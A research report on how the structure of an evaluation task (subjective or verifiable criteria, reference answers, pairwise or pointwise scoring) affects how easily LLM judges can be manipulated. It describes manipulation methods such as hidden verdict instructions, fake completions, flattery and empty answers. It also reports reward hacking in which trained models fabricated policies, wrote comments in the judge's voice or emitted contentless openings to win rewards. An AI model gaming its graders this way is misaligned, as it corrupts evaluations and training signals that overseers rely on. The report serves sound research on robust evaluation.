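# How the structure of an evaluation task affects the manipulability of LLM judges

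## What an LLM judge does and what manipulating it means

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to grade the output of another model or a person. It may give a mark out of ten, pick the better of two answers, or say whether an answer is correct. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a language model can grade kinds of work that simple marking programs can't. But a response can sometimes earn a higher grade without being better. How often this happens depends on the judge. It also depends on the task, because a judge of summaries has to weigh qualities on which competent readers differ, while an arithmetic problem has one right answer.

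### Origins

Automatic grading of text used to mean comparing it with something a person had written. BLEU, a standard measure for translations, and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, count the words and phrases the two texts share. Gu, Jiang and colleagues note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) that such measures are fast and consistent but do poorly on work like story writing, where overlap in wording is weak evidence of quality.

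The name "LLM-as-a-judge" and much of the practice come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They wrote 80 two-part questions, ranging from creative writing to mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six models. Then they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 people, most of them graduate students, which of two answers was better. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time and humans agreed with one another 81% of the time, excluding ties. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Either way, GPT-4 predicted one person's preference about as well as another person did. However, these were ordinary chat answers, and none were written to manipulate a judge.

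Researchers have since used LLM judges to evaluate translation, creative writing, reasoning and long answers to questions (*The Judge Who Never Admits*, 2026).

### One judgement from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to grade a model's summary of a news article. A program assembles a single piece of text, the prompt, from the article, the summary and some instructions. The judge takes in the prompt and writes a continuation, perhaps a few lines of reasoning followed by "Score: 7", and the program picks out the 7. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole operation as

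R = P_θ(X, C)

where X is the response (or responses) to grade, C is everything else in the prompt, P_θ is the language model with its trained parameters θ, and R is the result.

C can give the judge little guidance. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyzed nine common judge prompts in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* and found six possible components: a role for the judge, an instruction to score or compare, an instruction to work out its own answer first, a list of criteria, a request for an explanation, and an output format. Four of the nine prompts list no criteria, and only one has the judge solve the task first. With the less detailed prompts, the grade depends on whatever notion of quality the model learned in training.

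X and C also reach the judge as one stream of text. Although the developer knows where the instructions end and the summary begins, the model has to infer which words are instructions and which are material to grade.

The verdict can take several forms. In pointwise scoring, the judge grades a single response, either on a numerical scale or with a yes or no. In pairwise comparison, it sees two responses and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Six models make 15 pairs, and twenty make 190. Pointwise scoring needs fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences between responses, and its scores are likely to shift more when the developer changes the judge.

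The developer may also supply a reference answer, a known good answer for comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for factual tasks where the judge may not know the truth. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a reference gives the judge a target for correctness and coverage, and discourages it from favouring padded answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a set-up in which the judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and returns only "yes" or "no". A language model can handle differences in form between the response and the reference, whereas a simple string comparison fails when one gives 0.5 and the other gives 1/2, and fails more often when the answer is a sentence.

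*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes three main uses for a judge's verdicts. Some are used in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Others label data or filter it so that only examples above some grade go into a training set. Verdicts also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses, a scoring system rewards each one, and the model shifts towards the kinds of response that earned higher rewards.

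For training, developers often want a finer signal than a single verdict. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ask the judge eight times and use the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six out of eight gives 0.75. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. If the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the result is 7.4. With rewards this fine, a phrase that sways the judge only slightly can still become more common during training.

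### Error, bias and manipulation

An LLM judge can give a wrong grade even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, twice each with the order of the answers swapped, and in 14 of the 20 gradings it called an incorrect answer correct. In at least one case GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt led it to make a mistake. Telling it to work out its own solution first cut the failures to 6, and showing it a solution it had produced earlier without seeing the answers cut them to 3.

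Bias is systematic error, which pushes repeated measurements in the same direction, whereas random error scatters them. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences. Averaging many verdicts reduces random error but not bias. One well-known bias concerns the order in which answers appear. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its choice in 65% of cases and an early version of Anthropic's Claude in only 24%. Other biases involve surface cues, which are features of a response that sway the judge but do not bear on the criterion. Gu and colleagues list length, visual decoration such as emoji, emotional tone, and specific-looking detail such as figures and citations, whether or not the detail is true. A biased judge will misgrade work even when nobody is trying to manipulate the judge.

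Manipulation means changing a response so that its grade rises but its quality under the stated criterion does not. It may exploit an existing bias or something else, such as the judge's tendency to follow instructions. People often do it deliberately. Li and colleagues describe an author who submits an exam answer, a program or a benchmark entry and can write anything in it, but cannot alter the judge, its instructions or a competitor's work.

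Training can produce the same result without anyone designing it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model earns a high score in a way the score's designers did not intend. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The trained model began to use authoritative language and insert comments in the judge's voice, while its accuracy fell.

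Distinguishing manipulation from ordinary judge error requires a comparison. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) count only the increase in accepted wrong answers since the start of training, so that errors the judge was already making are not counted as hacking. A score can also rise because an edit really improved the response, so Li and colleagues subtract measured changes in quality from changes in score. This correction is only as reliable as the measure of quality, and people can reasonably disagree about how to measure the quality of a summary or an essay.

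### Four kinds of manipulation

Some manipulations hide instructions in the response. The hidden text tells the judge what verdict to give, or imitates a finished evaluation so that the judge continues from it. In a computer program, this text can go in a comment, where it doesn't affect what the program does. These manipulations depend on the single stream of text described above.

Persuasive claims are meant to make the work seem better, and they leave the judge's instructions unchanged. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) lists seven kinds of claim that can be added to a mathematical solution without changing the mathematics. They include assurances that an expert has checked the solution or that most people agree with it, flattery of the judge, appeals to pity, and reminders that the judge has approved similar reasoning before.

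A third kind of manipulation involves no attempt at the task. Zhao and colleagues found that a single punctuation mark, or a stock phrase for introducing a solution with nothing after it, could get many judges to answer "yes" even when the judges were given the reference answer. They first noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was producing only short openings like these, which its judge kept rewarding.

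The last kind of manipulation adds polish or length. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding anything new, and put the reworded copy before the original, so an answer with five points now had ten. This kind is the hardest to distinguish from improvement, because smoother sentences make a summary better if the criterion includes fluency but add nothing to a proof with a gap in it.

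Real cases mix these kinds of manipulation. One model that Liu and colleagues trained learned to refuse the user's request, cite a usage policy it had made up, and then assess its own refusal as appropriate. This combination of persuasion and a ready-made verdict fooled judges stronger than the model. Attackers can also target the judge instead of the response, for example by poisoning its training data or quietly rewriting its grading rubric. Al Masoud and colleagues survey such attacks, which are a different problem because they leave the response unchanged.

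### Two ways of counting

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which manipulation changes the verdict as intended. Suppose a judge compares 100 weak answers, each with a better one, and picks the better one every time. If someone then manipulates the weak answers and the judge prefers 30 of them, the attack success rate is 30%.

Suppose a judge chooses the weak answer in 10 of 100 pairs before the answers are manipulated, and in those 10 plus 20 more afterwards. One study might report a success rate of 30%, while another might count only the 20 new reversals among the 90 verdicts that could change and report 22%. In their pairwise tests, Li and colleagues count every failure to choose the reference answer, so their total includes the judge's ordinary mistakes. For pointwise scores, they count any rise that a change in quality does not explain, so a move from 3 to 4 counts as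 much as a move from 3 to 10. Rates from different studies, or from the two protocols within one study, are therefore not directly comparable.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong or empty responses that a judge accepts as correct. Lyu and colleagues measure it by submitting the same contentless string as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. A judge that accepts the string on 47 of them has a false positive rate of about 10%. Because the string is never a correct answer, the rate can be calculated without comparing verdicts before and after manipulation. It ignores good responses, so a judge that rejects everything scores a perfect 0%.

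A high false positive rate on a string harms training only if the model happens to write that string. Lyu and colleagues multiply the probability that the model writes the string by the probability that the judge accepts it. If a model writes a string in 1% of its responses, the judge accepts it half the time, and each training step uses 256 responses, the string earns about 1.3 rewards per step on average.

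### What "the task" consists of

People often sort tasks into subjective and objective ones and leave it there. At least four separate questions hide in that division.

This report compares evaluation tasks on four features. The first is whether the criterion is subjective, meaning competent people may disagree about it, or verifiable, meaning a definite procedure can settle it. The second is whether the judge has a reference answer. The third is whether the judge scores a response alone or compares it with another. The fourth is whether anything other than the judge checks the work, such as a program that matches final answers, an execution-based check (running code, usually against tests, and grading what it does) or a symbolic check (applying formal rules with computer algebra, a logic solver or a proof assistant).

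For any task, the developer can mostly choose whether the judge scores each output on its own or compares outputs. The other questions have roughly the following answers for four common tasks.

| Task | Criterion | Reference answer | Possible check besides the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Mostly subjective: relevance, fluency, coherence. Agreement with the source is easier to settle | A human-written summary, one of many good ones | Similarity to the reference; comparison of facts with the source |
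| Translation | Mixed: fidelity of meaning is firmer than fluency | A human translation, again one of many | Similarity to the reference |
| Code | Verifiable where there is a clear specification; subjective for style and readability | A working program, which a correct answer need not resemble | Running the code against tests |
| Mathematics | Verifiable for a final answer; harder for the quality of the reasoning | The final answer or a full worked solution | Matching the answer; computer algebra; formal proof |

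Subjective criteria are often vaguer than they need to be. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that used LLM judges on SummEval, a standard collection of graded summaries. SummEval came with a definition of fluency for its human graders. One paper's judge received that definition with a confusing addition, another's received a new definition, and the third's received none. The papers also used different rating scales.

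A single field can also contain several kinds of task. Running a function can verify that it works, but describing in English what it does is summarisation with code as the source. In mathematics, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) has judges use a rubric and a reference answer to give partial credit to a student's solution. The judges must assess missing steps, which they can't do by comparing final answers.

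A verifiable criterion also has an effect only if someone runs the procedure and its result counts towards the grade. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, every problem had a known answer, but the model's reward came from a judge that had no access to these answers. The researchers used them only to measure the model's accuracy.

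## Why a checkable criterion can limit manipulation

A judge that can identify an answer as wrong should be less likely to accept it because it sounds confident. This is the main argument for expecting evaluations of mathematics and code to resist manipulation better than evaluations of summaries. The argument applies only when the judge can identify the wrong answer, which it may fail to do even when the task has a right one.

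### Checkable, able to check, and checked

Suppose a response says that 17 × 24 = 398 and adds that a mathematics teacher has confirmed the result. The criterion is checkable in principle, because anyone who does the multiplication gets 408. But the judge may be unable to multiply, or may be able to and still not do it before giving its verdict. If it doesn't multiply, it can judge the response only by how it looks, and the teacher's supposed approval may strongly influence the grade. A checkable criterion therefore protects the grade only if the judge does the check and uses the result.

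Judges often fail to use abilities they have. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to at least one problem that Zheng and colleagues knew it could solve. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked three small commercial models whether proposed answers to competition mathematics questions were correct, without showing them any working. The models were right 55% of the time when they had to reply at once, and 85% of the time when they could first reason for up to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. The 55% is low partly because the researchers chose the 40 items so that immediate verdicts would be wrong on about half of them, but the questions and models were the same in both conditions.

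A reference answer makes checking easier, because comparing two numbers takes less skill than solving the problem. The judge still has to make the comparison, though, and it can fail. The judges that Zhao and colleagues tested accepted a lone punctuation mark as a correct answer even though the reference answer was in the prompt.

### An illustration with odds

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A judge has to accept or reject a wrong answer, and with nothing else to go on it is equally likely to do either, so the odds of acceptance are 1 to 1. A surface cue, such as the teacher's approval, triples those odds. If the judge checks the answer, the result of the check pushes the odds the other way:

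odds of accepting = starting odds × effect of the check × effect of the cue

A check that favours "wrong" by 2 to 1 multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1/2, and one that favours it by 20 to 1 multiplies them by 1/20. Odds of 3 to 20 mean 3 acceptances for every 20 rejections, or acceptance in 3 of 23 cases.

| Check | Odds without the cue | Acceptance without the cue | Odds with the cue | Acceptance with the cue |
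|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Favours "wrong" 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| Favours "wrong" 20 to 1 | 1 to 20 | 5% | 3 to 20 | 13% |

The weak check makes the judge more accurate but doesn't reduce the gain from manipulation, which is 25 percentage points without a check and 27 with the weak one. With the strong check, the gain falls to 8 points. How protected the judge appears also depends on the measure used. With the strong check, the cue overturns about 9% of the judge's rejections, compared with 50% without a check. But the cue also almost triples the number of wrong answers the judge accepts, a larger relative increase than with the weak check or no check.

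Enough cues can overcome even the strong check. Three separate cues that each tripled the odds of acceptance would bring them to 27 to 20, and the judge would accept 57% of the wrong answers. The calculation also assumes that the cue does not interfere with the check. If the cue led the judge to skip the check on 30% of wrong answers, acceptance would be 75% on those and 13% on the rest, or about 32% overall. A manipulation that interferes with checking can therefore get more wrong answers accepted than one that only makes the response more appealing.

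The illustration assumed even odds, but real judges may start out more inclined to accept. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell sound research ideas from unsound ones, using 1,099 machine-learning proposals with soundness scores from peer reviewers. According to *rTaste* (2026), a study of research judgement in AI agents, models are strongly biased towards approval when asked to make this distinction. If the judge in the illustration started at 4 to 1 in favour of accepting, it would accept 17% of wrong answers after the strong check, and 38% if the cue were also present.

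Multiplying odds seems to be a fair approximation of how real judges combine evidence, though they don't have to combine it this way. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 LLM judges to choose between pairs of responses and, separately, to compare the responses on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. A formula in which each attribute multiplies the odds by its own factor predicted each judge's choices correctly about 82% of the time.

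### Measuring manipulation without a right answer

If a judge accepts 398, a researcher knows that the judge has made a mistake. But if someone rewords a summary and its score rises from 6 to 8, nobody can show that the 8 is wrong without ground truth, meaning an independent record of the right grade. The 8 may be too high, but the 6 may also have been too low, or the rewording may have improved the summary.

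Researchers avoid this problem by changing only features that shouldn't matter and checking whether the grade changes. The order of two responses is the clearest example, since going first doesn't make a response better. If a judge picks a different winner after a swap, at least one of its verdicts was unjustified, although the test doesn't show which. A judge can also pass such tests and still be useless, for instance if it gives every summary the same score.

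The researcher also has to be right that the feature is irrelevant, which is harder with length than with order. Cao and colleagues found that wordier responses tended to be preferred in Nectar, a public collection of preferences between responses, but rejected in another collection, PPE Best-of-K. The same padding could therefore count as a real improvement by one collection's standard and as manipulation by the other's.

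Human judgement can also serve as the ground truth, but on hard questions people may not agree well enough for this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Ten researchers scored model-written proposals from 1 to 5. On the first pass, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, which is about chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When they reported strong confidence after this discussion, researchers outside it agreed with them 68% of the time. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the preferences in these pairs 77% of the time.

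The models did much worse. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60%, and the weakest model scored about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was at best slightly better than chance, and the other models were indistinguishable from chance. Swapping the order of the proposals shifted some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, and the models with the largest shifts tended to score worst.

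The comparison between models and people is a little unfair, because the human labels came from discussions and the models had none. In a comment on the post announcing *TASTE*, one of its authors acknowledged that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

The models also gave a lot of weight to the question that each proposal answered, which the researchers had supplied. They did so even though they were given the instructions for human graders, which said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a feature outside the criterion was apparently swaying the verdict without anyone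 trying to exploit it.

Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the disagreement among the researchers to different expectations about factual matters, such as how well a technique would generalise. Experiments could often settle these. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is not something an experiment could resolve. So part of the task was checkable in principle, but the researchers didn't have the results when they gave their scores.

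### Agreement with people on different criteria

TASTE and the studies in the rest of this section measure agreement or accuracy, not manipulation, so they are only indirectly relevant. If a judge's grades follow the criterion only loosely, other features of the response can affect the grades more.

The most direct comparison comes from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), because the same judges graded the same responses on different criteria. Three people and five LLM judges scored each of 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Mukherjee and colleagues class linguistic acceptability and hallucination (made-up content) as subjective criteria, and task quality as objective because it concerns constraints that a rater can verify. The table gives the average correlation between two sets of scores, where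 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucination | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the two subjective criteria, the LLM judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with the people. Averaging several judges' scores did not bring them closer to the human scores, because the average moved towards what the judges had in common. The judges seem to share a standard of quality that differs from the human one. If so, an edit that raises one judge's score will often raise other judges' scores too, and a panel may offer less protection against manipulation than its size suggests.

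Most of the gap between judges and people closed on task quality, as one would expect if a verifiable criterion ties judges' scores to the facts. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Task quality was the only verifiable criterion, and people also agreed with one another more on it, so it may simply have been clearer. The correlations are also modest. A judge's task quality scores account for only about 17% of the variation in a person's scores.

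It is also odd to call hallucination subjective, because someone with the right sources can often settle whether an answer has invented a fact. The judges' low agreement on hallucination could be due to facts they couldn't or didn't check as easily as to a difference in taste.

### Stable judges of subjective qualities

Judges of subjective qualities aren't necessarily easy to sway. Cao and colleagues distinguish how a judge compares two responses on each attribute (perception) from how much weight it gives each attribute in its overall choice (prioritisation). They excluded two of their 21 judges, whose comparisons depended heavily on the order of the responses. When two of the remaining judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, the 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans because they disagreed about whether specificity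 or insight mattered more. All of them rated the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict rated the other more insightful.

Each judge's priorities were also stable. When Cao and colleagues estimated them from separate halves of the data, the estimates' reliability ranged from 0.911 to 0.986, where 1 is perfect. Such a judge applies a consistent standard, even if other reasonable standards exist. If it rewards specific detail and can tell real detail from padding, a writer who wants a higher grade has to write a more specific response, which isn't manipulation.

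But consistency also makes a judge predictable, and the developer won't want all of its priorities. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness. Such a judge might detect that an answer is wrong and still choose it for its kind tone, because the error counts for too little in the verdict.

Judges also often disagreed about facts. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time, and on factual accuracy 64.2% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. On harmfulness, which depends more on values, they agreed 91.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement about facts is probably a selection effect, because if correctness often decides the winner, judges that pick different winners will often have disagreed about correctness. But when two judges disagree about whether an answer is right,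 at least one of them either didn't check it or checked it badly.

### Wrong answers with convincing explanations

A verifiable task can also be too hard for the judge, which may then rely on the explanation that comes with the answer. Whoever wrote the response controls that explanation. Zhu and colleagues tested how much explanations help by having 19 undergraduates, who had all passed a mathematics and reading test, each assess eight answers without an explanation and eight with one. The students were right on 83.6% of the answers without explanations and 80.9% of those with them. That difference of four judgements out of 152 is weak evidence that explanations did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

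Explanations did help the LLM raters. When they answered immediately, reading an explanation raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%, about as much as reasoning for themselves did. Even an explanation that argues for a wrong answer can help here, if it contains a visible mistake.

Training can make those mistakes less visible, even when nobody intends it to. Zhu and colleagues studied a small open model, Tulu3.1-8B, before and after preference training, which teaches a model to write the kinds of response that raters prefer. They examined the model's wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems that LLM raters had accepted when they saw only the answer. Reading the model's explanations led the raters to catch 72% of these errors before the preference training and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made the explanations more fluent and so removed signs of error.

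A similar problem arose with more capable models. Zhu and colleagues score explanations by how often raters who read them reach the right verdict. They give right and wrong answers equal weight, so a rater who accepts everything gets 50%. Across seven models and five sets of mathematics and factual questions, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. This may partly be because strong models fail mostly on hard problems, where mistakes are harder to see. A judge that evaluates a weak model's answers well may therefore do worse on a strong model's, even with the same criterion.

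Zhu and colleagues found two methods that helped raters. For mathematics, they had the explanation compared with the model's other attempts at the same problem, then rewritten to reveal inconsistencies. For factual questions, they used an external fact-check. Both methods gave raters information that the original explanation did not contain. Rewriting the explanations in a different style did not help, nor did adding wording that expressed the model's confidence more accurately.

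## Experiments that compare attack success across tasks

If a checkable criterion limits manipulation, the same attack should work less often on a mathematics answer than on a summary. Two research groups each tested the same attacks on several tasks and found large differences in success between tasks. But part of the difference comes from how they counted successes, and the choice of judge sometimes mattered more than the task.

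### Eight tasks and one set of attacks

Li and colleagues built RobustJudge, a program that adds manipulations to responses, submits them to LLM judges and records the verdicts. It covers eight tasks with 20 to 30 items each. Their August 2026 version gives these success rates for pairwise comparison, in which the judge chooses between a manipulated response and a reference answer:

| Task | Attack success rate |
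|---|---|
| Code generation or code summarisation | 74.0% |
| Text summarisation | 69.6% |
| The other of those two code tasks | 61.7% |
| Code translation | 44.9% |
| Machine translation | 35.3% |
| Logic, mathematics and knowledge questions | 28.3% to 30.9% |

The results at the bottom of the table fit the argument for checkable criteria. Questions in logic, mathematics and general knowledge have definite answers, and attacks on them succeeded less than half as often as attacks on text summaries. The results in the middle fit less well. Attacks worked somewhat better on code translation than on the translation of sentences, even though a program rewritten between C# and Java either does the same thing as the original or doesn't, while a sentence has many good translations.

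The paper's text and a caption disagree about which code task had the highest attack success rate, 74.0%: code generation (writing a program to fit a description) or code summarisation (describing a program in English). If it was code summarisation, the two summarisation tasks were the easiest to manipulate, but if it was code generation, the easiest task was one with a verifiable criterion. Either way, attacks on code generation succeeded at least 61.7% of the time, about twice the rate for mathematics. The judges graded these programs by reading them, without running any code.

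Each sample has only 20 items, so luck in the selection can move a rate by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Collecting several verdicts per item reduces the noise a little, but it doesn't correct for a sample of unusually easy problems. The gap between text summaries and mathematics is probably too large to be due to sampling luck, but the gap between code translation and machine translation could easily be.

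Attack success also varies more across judges than across tasks. On mathematics alone, the success rate ranges from 6.8% for the most resistant judge to 60.0% for the least resistant, a spread of 53 points. The spread between the highest and lowest tasks in the table is 46 points.

### What counts as a success in a comparison

Li and colleagues call their pairwise measure P-ASR. The judge sees each manipulated response next to the reference answer twice, once in each order, and has to pick one. For N items,

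P-ASR = (verdicts that do not choose the reference) ÷ 2N

Nothing in this calculation accounts for what the judge would have chosen before the manipulation. Suppose a judge prefers a model's unaltered summaries to the references 60% of the time, and the manipulated versions 70% of the time. Suppose it also prefers the model's mathematics answers 5% of the time before manipulation and 30% afterwards. P-ASR would be 70% for summaries and 30% for mathematics, much like the real table, although the manipulation gained 10 points on summaries and 25 on mathematics. (These numbers are invented.)

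The references make this a serious possibility. For text summarisation, they come from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles that uses the short list of highlights published with each article as its summary. The code summaries come from public repositories, where a programmer may have written one terse line. A judge could prefer a model's fuller summary to either kind of reference on its merits, but it has much less reason to prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

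An earlier version of the study, from November 2025, offers some evidence that this happened. It reports three attacks on every task, with four small open models as judges. Fake completion imitates a finished evaluation, fake reasoning adds praise written as if an assessor were thinking aloud, and the combined attack uses several methods at once. On the task listed as code generation, Qwen2.5-7B failed to choose the reference in 97.5% of verdicts under fake completion and 95% under fake reasoning, but only 22.5% under the combined attack. For OpenChat-3.5, the figures were 60%, 50% and 10%.

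This is odd, because the combined attack was the strongest overall. One explanation is that the judges already favored the model's programs over the references. The milder attacks would not have changed that, while the combined attack added so much strange text that the judges switched to the reference. If so, the 97.5% mostly reflects choices the judges would have made without an attack. On machine translation, by contrast, the combined attack beat fake completion with three of the four judges, as one would expect if the attack was causing the judges' choices.

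Other translation results also suggest a low starting rate, at least for a stronger judge. Llama-3.3-70B chose the reference every time under seven of the fifteen attacks that Li and colleagues tried. This would be unlikely if it often preferred the unaltered translations, although an attack that garbles a response could hide such a preference.

P-ASR also counts errors that come from weaknesses in the judge rather than from an attack. A judge that always picks the first response misses the reference in exactly half of its verdicts, so it scores 50% without any manipulation. A judge that can't follow the mathematics and guesses will also score about 50%.

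In the pairwise design, every judge is given a good answer alongside the manipulated one. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why attacks often succeed less in comparisons than in pointwise scoring. A second answer helps more in mathematics, where the judge can compare the final answers and work out which is right, than in summarization, where a second text gives it less to check against. The low attack success rates for mathematics therefore apply to judges that have a worked solution for comparison, and a judge given only one solution may be easier to fool.

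### What counts as a success for a score

For pointwise scores, Li and colleagues correct for changes in quality with a measure they call the improved score difference rate, or iSDR. For a single response marked out of ten,

iSDR = (score after − score before) ÷ 10 − (quality after − quality before)

Li and colleagues score quality from 0 to 1. For text they use BLEURT, a small trained model that estimates how close a response is in meaning to the reference. For code they use CodeBLEU, which compares the wording, syntax and data flow of two programs. They count an attack as successful when iSDR is above zero.

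Suppose a judge gives a summary 6 before and after manipulation, while measured quality falls from 0.55 to 0.45. iSDR is then 0 − (−0.10) = 0.10, and the attack counts as a success. An attack can also count as a success when the judge lowers the score. If the score falls from 6 to 5 and quality falls by 0.15, iSDR is 0.05.

This way of counting makes some sense when an attack damages the summary, since a judge that still gives a 6 after half the text is replaced with nonsense has failed. But adding a request for a high score to a good summary also makes the text less like the reference, even though the summary itself may be unchanged. The calculation also treats one mark out of ten as equal to 0.1 on BLEURT, though there is no particular reason the two scales should match.

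In the November 2025 version, Li and colleagues said they fixed the quality score at zero for mathematics, logic and knowledge questions because they considered similarity to a reference a poor guide to quality in those tasks. If the judge's score stays at 6, the attack therefore counts as a failure on a mathematics answer but can count as a success on a summary. This difference in counting would make summaries look more vulnerable even if judges treated the two tasks identically.

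The success measure visibly affected the published results. When Mistral-7B graded summaries containing a direct plea for a high score, its average score did not change, yet the reported success rate was 100%. When Qwen2.5 graded code summaries under an attack labelled "Empty", its average score fell by about one mark out of ten, and the reported success rate was again 100%. On mathematics, where the fixed quality score applied to Mistral's results, the direct plea lowered Mistral's average score by 0.8 marks and succeeded only 20% of the time. Most of these rates move in steps of 20 points, which suggests about five items per task, so they are useful mainly for seeing how the measure behaves.

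The correction has another problem. If quality is fixed, the raw change in score and iSDR should be identical, but on mathematics they match for only two of the four judges and differ by as much as 0.23 for the other two.

The translation results are stranger because the correction is nearly constant for each judge. It is about 0.26 for all fifteen attacks with OpenChat as the judge, and about 0.08 for fourteen of the fifteen with Qwen2.5. Similarity to a reference is measured without the judge and should depend on what an attack did to the translation. A correction that barely varies can't distinguish attacks that damaged a translation from attacks that left it intact.

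### Why translation once looked most vulnerable

In the November 2025 version, Li and colleagues ranked the tasks differently, concluding that text tasks such as translation and summarisation were the most vulnerable. They suggested that judges of text rely on surface features that are easy to fake. Their main evidence came from pointwise evaluation, where the combined attack on machine translation succeeded at least 90% of the time with each of the four judges, while the fake reasoning attack on mathematics succeeded 45% of the time with Qwen2.5.

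That comparison uses different attacks, and only one judge on the mathematics side. Averaging the published pointwise rates over all three attacks and all four judges gives a less tidy picture:

| Task, as named in the paper's task list | Average pointwise success rate |
|---|---|
| Text summarisation | 90% |
| Code generation | 85% |
| Code summarisation | 83% |
| Mathematics | 82% |
| Machine translation | 78% |
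| Code translation | 76% |
| Logic | 67% |
| Knowledge questions | 53% |

Summaries still rank highest, but mathematics ranks above translation. This ranking also depends on the labels, because the task list numbers mathematics sixth and logic seventh, while the text of the paper reverses them. The 45% figure belongs to the seventh task, so if the task list is right, Li and colleagues drew their conclusion about mathematics from the results for logic.

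The 2025 version presented machine translation as a prominent example of a vulnerable task, but in the 2026 pairwise results its attack success rate was 35.3%, only a few points above that of mathematics. Differences in protocol and measure explain much of the change. Within the 2025 version, the combined attack on translations had a success rate against OpenChat of 100% in pointwise scoring and 28% in pairwise comparison. Al Masoud and colleagues nevertheless repeated the older ranking in their April 2026 survey.

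### Prompts and judges

Changing the judge's instructions can matter as much as changing the task. Li and colleagues tested three common prompts on machine translation alone, using the same attacks and judges. The table gives the success rate of fake completion for two of the judges:

| Judge | Vanilla prompt | Arena-Hard prompt | Google Vertex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 0% | 73% |
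| Mistral-7B | 38% | 96% | 49% |

Arena-Hard is the only one of these prompts that tells the judge to work out its own answer first, which should help it resist attacks. With this prompt, Llama was completely protected but Mistral had almost no protection. Llama was easier to manipulate than Mistral with the Google Vertex prompt, so a study that used only one of these two prompts would have ranked the models differently depending on which it chose.

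Li and colleagues then searched for a safer prompt by changing one component at a time and keeping whichever version best resisted fake completion. They tuned the prompt on Chinese-to-English translation with OpenChat as the judge, then tested it on other languages, attacks and judges. The tuned prompt helped Mistral most, cutting the average success rate of the three attacks from between 40% and 62% with the standard prompts to 17.5%.

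They also wrote that the new prompt improved OpenChat's resistance, to 6.1%, from 20.1% with Arena-Hard and 23.1% with Google Vertex. But their table gives 2.1% and 3.1% for those two prompts, and the individual results match it. So the new prompt seems to have been slightly worse than both for OpenChat, the judge they tuned it on.

Judge size made a large difference to attack success in pairwise comparison but little in pointwise scoring. Averaged over the fifteen attacks on translation, pointwise success was 65% for Llama-3.1-8B and 61% for Llama-3.3-70B, which has about nine times as many parameters. The pairwise rates were 30% and 4%, so pointwise tests alone would miss most of the larger model's advantage.

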